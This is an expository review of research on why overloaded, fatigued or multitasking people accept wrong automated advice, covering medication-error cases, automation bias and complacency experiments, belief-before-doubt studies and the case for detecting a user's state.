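# Cognitive overload, fatigue and the uncritical acceptance of automated advice

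## What overload, fatigue and uncritical acceptance mean

Automated advice is any output of a computer system that a person may accept or reject, such as a diagnosis, an alert, an answer to a question or a proposed action. Pharmacists, pilots, radiologists and office workers receive it, and accepting it usually saves them time and prevents mistakes. But some of it is wrong, and people sometimes accept wrong advice without looking at the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with tools and machines, have tried to explain why since at least the 1990s. One popular explanation is that busy or tired people check less. Some designers conclude from this that a system should detect when its user is overloaded or fatigued and then change what it does.

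A case from a San Francisco hospital shows how hard that explanation is to apply to a single event. The broadcaster WGBH reported in *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) that Brooke Levitt, a nurse ten months into her job, had a prescription for 39 pills of the antibiotic Septra for a 16-year-old boy. The dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the barcode on the first pill, the system showed 39 pills as the intended dose. She thought the boy might be in a research programme. He swallowed all the pills, and hours later he had a severe seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

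Overload or fatigue was the cause only if Levitt was overloaded or fatigued at that moment, and if a fresh nurse with the same pills and the same screen would have been more likely to stop. WGBH reported nothing about Levitt's own workload or sleep, and a single event can't show what a fresh nurse would have done. Other factors could also explain what happened. Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed Levitt, told WGBH that people defer to technology because they have got used to its being right more often than they are, which would affect a rested nurse as well. Levitt was also fairly new and did not want to bother a colleague. Workload did play a part, but it was the head nurse's workload, which a device that measured only Levitt's state would not have detected.

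Writers on clinical AI often state the general claim more confidently than such cases allow. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, wrote that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of their shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists fatigue, overload and complexity among the conditions that worsen over-reliance. Guidance for the British health service, Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, is more cautious and lists time pressure and a clinician's lack of confidence in the task as potential causes. Having several tasks at once, being at the end of a shift and being under time pressure are different conditions, and evidence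 about one does not carry over to the others. Not all experiments on sleep loss have found what the remark about shifts would predict.

### Workload and overload

Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's attention and memory, relative to what that person has available. The same drug round may be light work for a nurse with twenty years' experience and heavy work for a new one. Specialists have not agreed on a single definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, called it arguably the most invoked multidimensional construct in human factors and acknowledged uncertainties in how to characterise it. *Examining the Mental Workload Associated With Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* sets out part of the disagreement, which is whether workload belongs to the task (so many jobs in so much time) or arises between the task and the person. The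 international standard ISO 10075-1, as summarised in *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, uses "mental stress" for the constraints on the operator and "mental strain" for the effect on the operator of meeting them. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital's software can count the orders waiting for a nurse, but the count does not show how much effort they demand of her.

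Overload is workload beyond what a person can meet, so some of the work is dropped or done worse. Checking advice is an obvious thing to drop, because the job still looks finished without it. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* describes a state short of overload in drone pilots and other operators, in which the person keeps performance up but only by working close to the limit of their capacity. This usually lasts only a while and leads to fatigue. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that someone is coping comfortably.

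Multitasking, time pressure and stress can each accompany high workload, but they are different conditions. Multitasking means having two or more tasks in hand over the same period, so that attention has to divide or switch. Time pressure means having less time than the task needs at the person's usual standard of care, and it can affect even a single easy task. Stress, in ordinary usage and in most of psychology, is an emotional and bodily response to a demand or threat, so a surgeon waiting for a test result may feel great stress with nothing to do. The ISO standard instead applies the word to the demand itself. An experiment that only gives people a second task does not test what happens when they are frightened or rushed.

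### Fatigue and underload

Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to exert effort. Chong and Baldwin (2021) distinguished three origins of fatigue in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, their review of research on driving.

Sleep-related fatigue depends on how long a person has been awake, how well they slept and what time it is. *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue* explains it with the "two-process model", in which the need for sleep builds up while a person is awake and an internal clock raises and lowers alertness over the day. A nurse may therefore be sleepy at four in the morning even after a decent rest the day before. Active fatigue comes from long work on a demanding task, and a full night's sleep does not prevent it. Passive fatigue comes from monotony, such as spending hours monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention.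 According to *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*, passive fatigue causes sleepiness and loss of attention without typical symptoms such as yawning, which makes it easy for a supervisor to miss.

The phrase "end of the shift" covers all of these at once. By then the worker has been awake and working longer, it is later in the day, and some of the hours may have been dull. If errors rise late in a shift, the rise alone does not show which of these is responsible. Motivation also matters because greater motivation can counteract mental fatigue, as *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* notes. A tired person who thinks a decision is important may therefore still check it.

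Passive fatigue is closely tied to underload, which is workload too low to hold a person's attention. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the relation between workload and performance as an inverted U, with people performing best at moderate workloads and making more errors when workload is very low or very high. In *Subjective Perceptions of Occupational Fatigue in Community Pharmacists*, one pharmacist said, "I function better on a day where we're consistently busy." Pharmacists also described working on "autopilot", even when the pharmacy was not slow, and forgetting the details of a prescription they had recently verified. These are recollections rather than error counts, but they suggest that an underloaded pharmacist could miss an error by checking a prescription inattentively, just as an overloaded one could by not checking it at all.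 Reducing the workload might help the overloaded pharmacist but would probably make things worse for the underloaded one, so a system that detects only "low attention" does not have enough information to choose a response.

Researchers usually measure overload and fatigue with a few standard instruments. The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a single question with nine grades, from extremely alert to so sleepy that staying awake takes great effort. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, which often lasts ten minutes, people respond as fast as possible to a signal that appears at irregular intervals. The experimenter counts the slow responses, conventionally those over half a second. A bad score on these instruments shows that people were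 overloaded or sleepy, but researchers must measure separately whether this led them to accept advice without checking it.

### Complacency, bias and the two kinds of error

Checking advice means looking at independent evidence before accepting it. Levitt could have checked the dose by calling the pharmacy or looking up the normal dose for a boy of his size. Her scan was not a check, because it only repeated the prescribed dose.

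A second medication error illustrates the remaining terms. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a hospital patient who needed the anti-seizure drug Dilantin. The handwritten entry on the medication record was correct, but a pharmacy staff member had accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system, and the screen of the ward's dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem. The nurse noticed the discrepancy and believed the screen. By the next morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

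This is automation bias, which means using automated advice instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. The two overlap, but the nurse is a poor example of complacency because she compared the sources and saw the conflict. A nurse who had stopped comparing them would be a better example. How much monitoring is warranted depends on how reliable the system is. A cabinet that errs once in a million doses needs less watching than one that errs once in twenty, and a single missed failure does not show that the user was watching too little.

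The nurse made a commission error, which means following wrong advice. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes an excessive dose and no warning appears. When a system normally gives warnings, its silence amounts to advice that nothing is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both errors in a simulated prescribing experiment. Compared with participants who had no decision support, those with correct support made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors, and those with incorrect support made 86.6% more. When the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than the unaided group. The reduction under correct support matters as much as the increase under incorrect support, because a remedy that made people distrust every alert would lose that benefit.

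The main measure used from here on is wrong-advice acceptance, the share of incorrect advice that a person accepts. It includes cases in which the person would have made the same mistake alone. A narrower measure counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up. PSQH reviewed research on clinicians and put that figure at between 6% and 11%. To show that advice caused an error, an experimenter needs either a decision recorded before the advice was given or a comparison group without advice. Showing that overload or fatigue contributed also requires comparing people in that state with people who are not.

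Overload is only part of this account. PSQH lists people's preference for the least mental effort as one source of both complacency and bias, and says this preference is likely to matter more under multitasking, heavy workloads and time pressure. It also lists the belief that technology analyses better than people do, which a well-rested person may hold as firmly as a tired one.

### Accepting more is not accepting uncritically

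Suppose a system gives a user 120 recommendations, of which 100 are correct and 20 are wrong. When rested, the user accepts 90 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The table compares this with three possible results under load. All the numbers are invented. The last column is the number of correct recommendations rejected plus the number of wrong ones accepted.

| User | Correct advice accepted (of 100) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong-advice acceptance | All mistakes |
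|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 90 | 6 | 30% | 16 |
| Under load: worse discrimination | 98 | 12 | 60% | 14 |
| Under load: general rejection | 70 | 4 | 20% | 34 |
| Under load: better use | 98 | 6 | 30% | 8 |

A researcher who recorded only total acceptance would see it rise from 96 to 110 under worse discrimination and from 96 to 104 under better use, and might report over-reliance in both cases, although the user accepts more wrong advice only in the first. Under general rejection, acceptance of wrong advice falls to 20%, which looks like an improvement, but the user also rejects 30 good recommendations. Health Education England uses the term "aversion bias" for scepticism about AI despite strong evidence for it. In a widely cited paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse".

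The user who accepts 98 and 12 is the one the popular explanation has in mind, and even this case needs some unpacking. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 60 percentage points (90% less 30%) to 38 (98% less 60%), so on a plain reading the user tells good advice from bad less well. Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes, gives another reading. Its measure of ability is

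d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The rested user scores about 1.8, and so does the user who accepts 98 and 12. On this reading the ability is intact and the user has lowered the bar for saying yes. Either way, twice as many wrong recommendations get through.

Whether that is worse overall depends on the stakes. The user who accepts 98 and 12 makes 14 mistakes against the rested user's 16, and does worse overall only if accepting a wrong recommendation causes more than about one and a third times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That is probably true of drug doses but may not be true of suggested edits to an email. The counts also don't show whether the user misread independent evidence or never looked at it, so a study of uncritical acceptance should also record the checking itself,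 for instance by logging whether people opened the patient's file.

### The argument for detecting a user's state

State detection is inferring a user's overload or fatigue from behaviour or bodily signals, such as typing, eye movements or heart rate. The case for building it into advice systems rests on four premises, which must all hold for the same state. For example, a system that recognised sleepiness perfectly would prevent few errors if only multitasking made people accept wrong advice.

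1. **Overload and fatigue raise wrong-advice acceptance.** Theories of attention and effort give reasons to expect this. The test lies in experiments on multitasking, mental load, time pressure and sleep loss, and in what happens to people who face a long run of alerts or requests for approval.

2. **Systems can infer these states well enough.** How good is good enough depends on what follows, since a false alarm burdens a user who was coping and a miss leaves an overloaded one without help. Parasuraman and Riley also warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict how people will use automation, even though workload influences it. An accurate reading of someone's workload may therefore still be a poor guide to whether they will accept the next wrong answer.

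3. **Acting on the inference reduces errors.** One option is adaptive automation, in which the system changes how much it does, or how it presents advice, according to the user's state or the situation. Another is friction, a deliberate delay or extra step that makes a person think before accepting. An extra step is also extra work, and the overloaded user is the person with least room for it.

4. **The benefit outweighs the privacy and other costs, and no less intrusive measure does as well.** Data on a worker's tiredness may interest an employer or an insurer, and function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one for which someone collected them, is a standing risk. The alternatives to beat include fewer alerts, shorter shifts and the same friction for every user, none of which requires a system to know who is tired.

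## Why overload or tiredness might weaken checking

At least four explanations could link overload or tiredness to weaker checking. More than one may be true, but they imply different things about who stops checking and when, so experiments on multitasking, hard tasks and sleep loss can test them.

### Checking competes for attention

The simplest explanation is that people can attend to only so much at once. Checking a dose competes for attention with the telephone, the queue and the next prescription. People tend to skip the check because nothing prompts it. A phone keeps ringing until someone answers it, but an unchecked dose looks the same on the screen as a checked one.

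On this account, the other tasks weaken checking, so it should recover once they stop. Tasks that use the same sense as the check should interfere most. For example, reading a second screen should weaken a visual check more than listening to a colleague would. Multitasking is therefore the natural test, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known one in 1993. The account fits sleep loss less directly, because a sleepy person may have no competing task. To explain that case, it must also assume that sleep loss reduces a person's available attention.

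### When a check is worth its cost

Attention is only one of the costs of checking. Others are time, effort and the awkwardness of bothering a colleague, which helped to stop Levitt. A person may weigh these costs, perhaps without noticing, against what the check is likely to save. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss from following wrong advice and c the cost of checking. Someone who accepts the advice unchecked faces an expected loss of p × L. Someone who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, which comes to p × (1 − d) × L + c. Checking pays when this second sum is the smaller, that is, when

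p × d × L > c.

Suppose that 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong (p = 0.05), that a check catches four errors in five (d = 0.8) and that each uncaught error causes 100 minutes of extra work (L = 100). A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes 2 minutes. If the user is so busy that the same check delays other work and sets her back the equivalent of 6 minutes, it is not worth doing. Skipping it is then reasonable, even though she will accept more wrong advice, and a rule that forced her to check would waste the equivalent of 2 minutes on every recommendation.

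That conclusion depends on whose losses L includes. A check takes the nurse's time, but the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong dose. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, the check is worth 40, so a burden of 6 doesn't justify skipping it. A nurse who counts only her own losses may skip checks that her hospital and patients would want her to make.

Load can also make a check less effective. In the first example, a hurried check that catches two in five errors is worth only 2 minutes. The user also has to estimate p. If she has seen only correct advice for months, she may put it at 1%. The check will then seem worth 0.8 of a minute, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes even when she has time to spare.

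The formula leaves things out, such as the chance that a check leads someone to reject good advice. Unlike the attention account, though, it predicts that load should reduce the checking of low-stakes advice first and have little effect on the checking of high-stakes advice. It also implies that load often changes nothing. With L at 100 and d at 0.8, a person should check whenever p is above 2.5% if the burden of checking is 2, and above 7.5% if load raises it to 6. The extra load matters only when p is between those two figures.

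*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides some evidence that people economise in this way. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which they could verify by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates. The students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a check took two readings, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch the effect. Over the session, they opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings and kept opening nearly all the essential ones.

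In a second experiment, with 88 students, half saw the aid fail once at the start. When it later gave another wrong diagnosis, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. This would be expected if the early failure raised their estimate of p. But a long run of correct advice should have lowered the estimate, and students who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had received 5. The falls in checking were also small, and adding steps to a check is different from increasing the user's overall workload.

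### Belief before doubt

Deciding whether advice is worth checking assumes that a person can understand it without yet accepting or rejecting it. Following Spinoza, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) argued instead, in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and can reject it only in a separate, later step. If that step takes effort, distraction should prevent it, and people should go on believing false claims. Distraction should not affect belief in true claims, because they need no second step.

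In their first study, 35 students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The experimenters said the odd words were Hopi, but had invented them so that nobody could judge the statements from prior knowledge. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and after most of them the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. Afterwards the students had to say which statements had been true and which false.

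| | Correctly identified, no interruption | Correctly identified, interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |

Interruption hurt memory only for the false statements. Students remembered 33% of these as true when interrupted and 21% when not, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Guessing does not easily explain the pattern, because when students misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true. In a second study, participants saw smiling faces instead of sentences and were told whether each smile was sincere. Interruption cut correct identification of the false smiles from 65% to 35%, even when participants learned that a smile was false before they saw it. Only 18 people contributed data, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from learning this beforehand.

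Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone extended the idea to decisions in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports in which red type marked the false statements. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Participants who had to search for digits while reading the false statements were more influenced by them when choosing a sentence than undistracted participants were. Time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read about.

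Later researchers questioned how far the result extends. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that being told a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing, so there is little to remember except "false". They showed 20 students faces with statements about each person. Interruption made the students worse at remembering that a statement was false when its denial was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", but not when its denial was informative, as with "this person owns a television". In a second experiment, people responded faster to a word implied by a statement when they knew the statement was true than when they did not yet know whether it was. If understanding a statement meant believing it, they should have responded equally fast in both cases. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, noted that most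 of the supporting experiments used fictitious facts. A pharmacist who reads a wrong dose, by contrast, often knows something that contradicts it.

The most direct challenge came from close variants of the sentencing experiment. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students in Brussels listen to crime reports in which one voice read true statements and another read false ones. Half the students also had to count forms of a common French verb. The false statements influenced both groups' judgments to about the same degree. A second experiment, in which 43 students read the reports from a screen much as in the original, gave the same result. The distracted students there answered only 18% of the digit trials correctly, so it is unclear how seriously they took the distracting task. The first experiment did not have this problem, since the distracted students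 detected over 70% of the verb forms. Distraction made memory worse overall in both experiments.

So it is doubtful that distraction makes people keep false beliefs. If Pantazi and colleagues are right, rested and undistracted users have the problem too, and a system that protected only overloaded users would leave most of it unsolved. These experiments also differ from ordinary use of automated advice because the experimenters told participants which statements were false, whereas nobody tells a nurse that a recommended dose is wrong. Gilbert's theory applies best to someone who has found contrary evidence but loses track of it when the phone rings. It does not explain why she might never look for that evidence.

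### Protecting the main goal

In 1997 the psychologist Robert Hockey proposed a "compensatory control" model, in which a person who is falling behind can either put in more effort or accept worse performance. People protect the goal they rank highest and let lesser ones slip, so their main results may look normal while they do worse on side tasks, take short cuts and finish the day exhausted.

Two pharmacists can be equally tired at the end of a long night and still check differently. One keeps checking and lets the queue grow because she thinks the point of the job is to hand over the right drug, while the other drops the checks because he thinks the point is to clear the queue by eight. The model also allows checking to increase if a person notices that she is tired and takes extra care. It does not depend on the disputed idea that willpower is a resource that runs out, because the second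 pharmacist could still check if he thought it mattered enough.

This flexibility makes the model hard to refute, because one can call checking a secondary goal if it falls and the main goal if it holds up. A fair test has to set the ranking of goals in advance, for instance by paying some participants for accuracy and others for speed.

### Not looking, not seeing and not believing

People can also open all the right evidence and still follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues could study this because each reading in their simulation stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, and the software recorded the clicks. In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students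 without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

Only 7 of those 18 had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The time students spent on each reading helps to explain this. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, whereas those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who accepted it, 6 had not checked completely. Another 4 had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these 4 said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but it was much lower. The remaining student knew what the readings showed but followed the aid anyway,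 and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues compare the middle group to people who look at something without seeing it. They questioned the students after the decision, so some may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to match their choice. The numbers are also very small. Even so, the obvious way to log checking, counting the files users open, would overstate how much they check. In the first experiment, it would have recorded a full check for most of the students who went wrong.

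A person who finds that a check takes too much effort is unlikely to start it, so effort explains missing clicks better than wasted ones. Limited attention can explain both, since a student may keep clicking out of habit while thinking about something else. Excessive trust in the aid seems to explain knowingly discounting the evidence better than effort or limited attention does. Neither experiment compared students under high and low load, so they show that these failures occur but not that overload makes them more common.

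### What each explanation predicts

The effect of task difficulty is the hardest to predict. Difficulty is a reason to skip a check when it makes checking slower and less likely to succeed, but it may also lead the user to check because she suspects the system is more likely to be wrong. If she has no good answer of her own, following the advice may be the best she can do, even though it is wrong more often than on easier tasks.

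Studies of multitasking and sleep loss could better distinguish between these explanations. If people with several tasks check less even when an error would have very serious consequences, limited attention is a more likely reason than a judgement that checking isn't worth the effort. Hockey's account would gain support if sleep-deprived people whose main job is to verify each diagnosis kept doing so while their side tasks got worse.

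| Explanation | Multitasking | Hard task | Sleep loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Less checking, especially if both tasks need the eyes | Less checking if the task leaves little attention to spare | Less checking, or looking without seeing, if sleep loss reduces attention |
| Cost and benefit | Less checking of low-stakes advice, little change at high stakes | Could go either way | Less checking of low-stakes advice if effort feels more costly |
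| Belief before doubt | As much looking, but wrong advice more often survives contrary evidence | The same, if the difficulty distracts | The same, if sleep loss makes rejecting a claim harder |
| Compensatory control | Less checking only where it is a secondary goal | Less checking only where it is a secondary goal | Steady or increased checking where it is the main goal, less where it is secondary |

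## Multitasking and missed automation failures

The clearest evidence that load weakens checking comes from experiments in which people monitor a machine for failures rather than take its advice. Many of these experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which NASA developed to simulate some of a pilot's work for people who may never have flown. Participants do several tasks on one computer screen. They use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred (tracking), switch pumps on and off to hold fuel tanks at a set level (fuel management) and watch gauges for abnormal readings (system monitoring). The full version adds radio messages. The experimenter can automate any of these tasks and decide when the automation will fail.

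People can easily see that the tracking needs attention when the target drifts off centre, but the gauges look normal most of the time and, like an unchecked dose, are easy to neglect.

### The 1993 experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants did tracking and fuel management tasks by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and handled malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine handled a constant 88% of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56% for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

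People detected 33% of the automated routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In another experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure whether or not the reliability varied.

The contrast between 33% and 82% shows that constant reliability made busy people worse at catching failures. Both groups had three tasks, so it does not measure the effect of multitasking. The evidence about multitasking comes from the people who only monitored. They did far better than the busy people with constant reliability and somewhat better than those with variable reliability.

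A low detection rate doesn't always mean that the person and the machine did badly together. The table shows their combined performance over 100 malfunctions, assuming that the 33% applies equally at both constant levels and that the alternating routine spent half its time at each.

| Routine's reliability | Handled by the routine | Left for the person | Caught by the person | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
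| Constant 88% | 88 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Constant 56% | 56 | 44 | 15 | 29 |
| Alternating 56% and 88% | 72 | 28 | 23 | 5 |

On these assumptions, people using the constant 88% routine missed two-thirds of its failures, but only 8 in 100 malfunctions got past both the routine and the person. The alternating group was far more watchful, and 5 in 100 got through. The constant 56% routine was the most dangerous because it left many malfunctions for the person to catch.

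### Earlier and later tests

Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency in 1989 but did not find it. Their participants did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, some with an aid that pointed out aircraft on course to conflict. The aid failed twice, and the people who had it were not reliably worse at spotting conflicts. They had no other task, so the result fits the later finding that people who only monitor do well. It also suggests that a long, dull task does not produce complacency by itself, although two failures per person is limited evidence.

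The automation in the 1993 experiment failed often, which gave people a reason to keep watching, but real equipment may fail only once in months. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail just once, either early or late in a half-hour session. People with other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session. Each person had only one failure to detect, so the exact rates are uncertain, but this experiment is closer to the situation that worries airlines and hospitals.

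Evidence for the result about constant reliability is mixed. Singh et al. (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, reported it again for 24 people who were not pilots. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people monitored automation less well when it was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable. But in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they detected failures about equally well on all three and looked at each about equally. The researchers suggest that people may form one level of trust for a whole system instead of one for each display.

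Participants in that last experiment also detected fewer failures when workload was high. Each of them worked under both high and low workload, so differences in how careful people are can't explain the result.

### Where people look and what they trust

A person can miss an automation failure because they never looked at the gauge or because they looked and did not notice, and the miss alone does not show which. Bagheri and Jamieson addressed this problem in a paper for Vincenzi's *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004), which considered people's trust and monitoring behaviour as well as their missed failures. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, reviewed several eye-tracking studies and reported that people who missed automation errors tended to look less at the automated display.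 Two attempts to solve the problem by moving that display to the centre of the screen failed. People were giving their attention to the tasks they had to do by hand, and the gauges' position was apparently not the main difficulty.

*Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) summarises an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018). When the researchers made the tracking task harder, participants looked at the monitoring task less often and also reported less trust in the automation. Limited attention can explain the drop in monitoring, because the harder tracking task left less time for anything else. Over-trust can't explain it, because people who trust a system less have more reason to watch it.

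In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) describe Karpinsky's result as a chain in which load reduces trust and lower trust then reduces looking. It seems at least as likely that load reduced trust and looking separately. In their own experiment, trust instead rose with workload when the scenario involved risk. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to find out whether an overloaded person is still checking.

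Sato's 2020 experiment also varied which task had priority. This is close to a proper test of Hockey's compensatory control model, because the experimenter ranks the goals in advance. Setting priorities can remove the drop in trust under load, but Hockey's model is about effort and performance. The results would support it only if people who put monitoring first kept checking the gauges and catching failures while their tracking got worse.

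### How much monitoring is enough?

*Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) quotes an aviation definition that attributes complacency to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had not shown the assumption to be unjustified. A person with several displays can't watch them all continuously, so even someone who divides their time optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. In Moray and Inagaki's view, a person is complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would.

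The rule for when a check is worth its cost shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that a failure stays visible for T seconds, that the automation fails f times a second on average, that a missed failure costs L and that a glance at the gauges costs c in lost tracking. If glances are at least T seconds apart and always reveal a failure that is there, the chance that a glance finds one is f × T. A glance is then worth making when

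f × T × L > c.

Suppose malfunctions occur every 40 seconds on average and stay visible for 10 seconds. Automation that is 88% reliable misses 12% of them, so a glance has a 3% chance of finding a missed one. With 56% reliability, the chance is 11%. If looking away from other tasks does a twentieth as much harm as missing a failure, a glance is worthwhile with the less reliable system but not with the more reliable one. When monitoring is the only task, a glance does almost no harm and is worthwhile with either system.

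A sensible person could therefore catch nearly every failure when monitoring was the only job and miss many when it was one of three. In an invented example, someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch only a third of failures lasting 10 seconds, even with perfect eyesight. We can't tell from the 1993 detection rates how much a glance disrupted the participants' other tasks or how much they cared about missing a malfunction.

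Sensible sampling may not explain the whole pattern. People with the constant 56% routine faced the most failures and so had the most reason to look. If they did about as badly as people with the constant 88% routine, they were probably looking too little, especially since the alternating group caught most failures while doing the same three tasks. This argument is weaker if the alternating group did worse at tracking or fuel management as a result. Other evidence also suggests that people do respond to reliability. Merritt and colleagues' review includes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who monitored without automation.

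Researchers can also define the required monitoring in advance. In Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule simulation, verifying each diagnosis required specific readings, so the researchers could identify an incomplete check even when the diagnosis was correct. This helps answer the objection, which Merritt and colleagues also raise, that it is somewhat circular to infer complacency only when an error has occurred. But it doesn't settle whether verifying a diagnosis was worth the time.

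The dispute affects what a remedy can achieve. A reminder to watch the gauges may help people who are looking less than they should, but it will make people who already divide their time sensibly do worse at another task. Removing one of the other tasks would help in both cases. Researchers have also tried returning the monitored task to manual control for a while.

### Are some people more complacent?

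If complacency were a stable personal trait, an employer could screen for it before giving someone a monitoring job, and no system would have to track the person's state from minute to minute. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this purpose in 1993. Most of its items ask how much people trust particular machines, for example whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

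Merritt and colleagues thought an earlier measure of complacency came too close to measuring trust in general. They wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation, many of them about busy situations, and gave them to 475 people online. The items formed two scales, one about using automation to ease workload and one about the need to monitor it. People who thought monitoring mattered more tended to say they would monitor more often in imagined scenarios. Scores on the monitoring scale correlated at −0.42 with complacency in those scenarios, accounting for about 18% of the variation in answers. The workload scale did not correlate significantly with complacency.

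Both measures in that correlation were self-reported, and nobody observed how participants actually monitored automation. People who approve of checking may overestimate how much of it they would do when busy. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. This evidence does not make a good case for selecting monitors by questionnaire.

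### Busy aviators and automation prompts

A recent US Army study comes closer to testing automated advice, because its participants could accept or ignore a prompt. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a version of the task battery with four tasks. They could automate any task at any time, and a prompt to do so appeared when their performance fell below a threshold. The automation was either 70% or 90% reliable.

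The aviators rated their workload during the trials. Their ratings averaged 20.78 where they followed prompts and 15.85 where they did not, and the association between workload and following prompts remained in a second statistical test. Ranes and colleagues conclude that the aviators accepted prompts as a practical way of coping with their workload.

That may be right, but it does not show that busy aviators accepted wrong prompts. The researchers recorded whether an aviator switched on the automation after a prompt, but they did not separate prompts worth following from those that weren't, so we can't calculate how often aviators accepted wrong advice. The same association would appear if busy aviators accepted more good prompts and the same number of bad ones. There is some reason to think many of the prompts were good, because task scores were about one point higher on average when the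 automation was on for an extra 10% of the time.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. The experimenters varied the order of easy and hard periods, but the order did not significantly affect how much the aviators used automation. The link with prompts depends on the aviators' own ratings. Prompts appeared when performance had dropped, and an aviator who was struggling badly would have given a higher rating and had more to gain from help. Dealing with a prompt may also have added to the workload.

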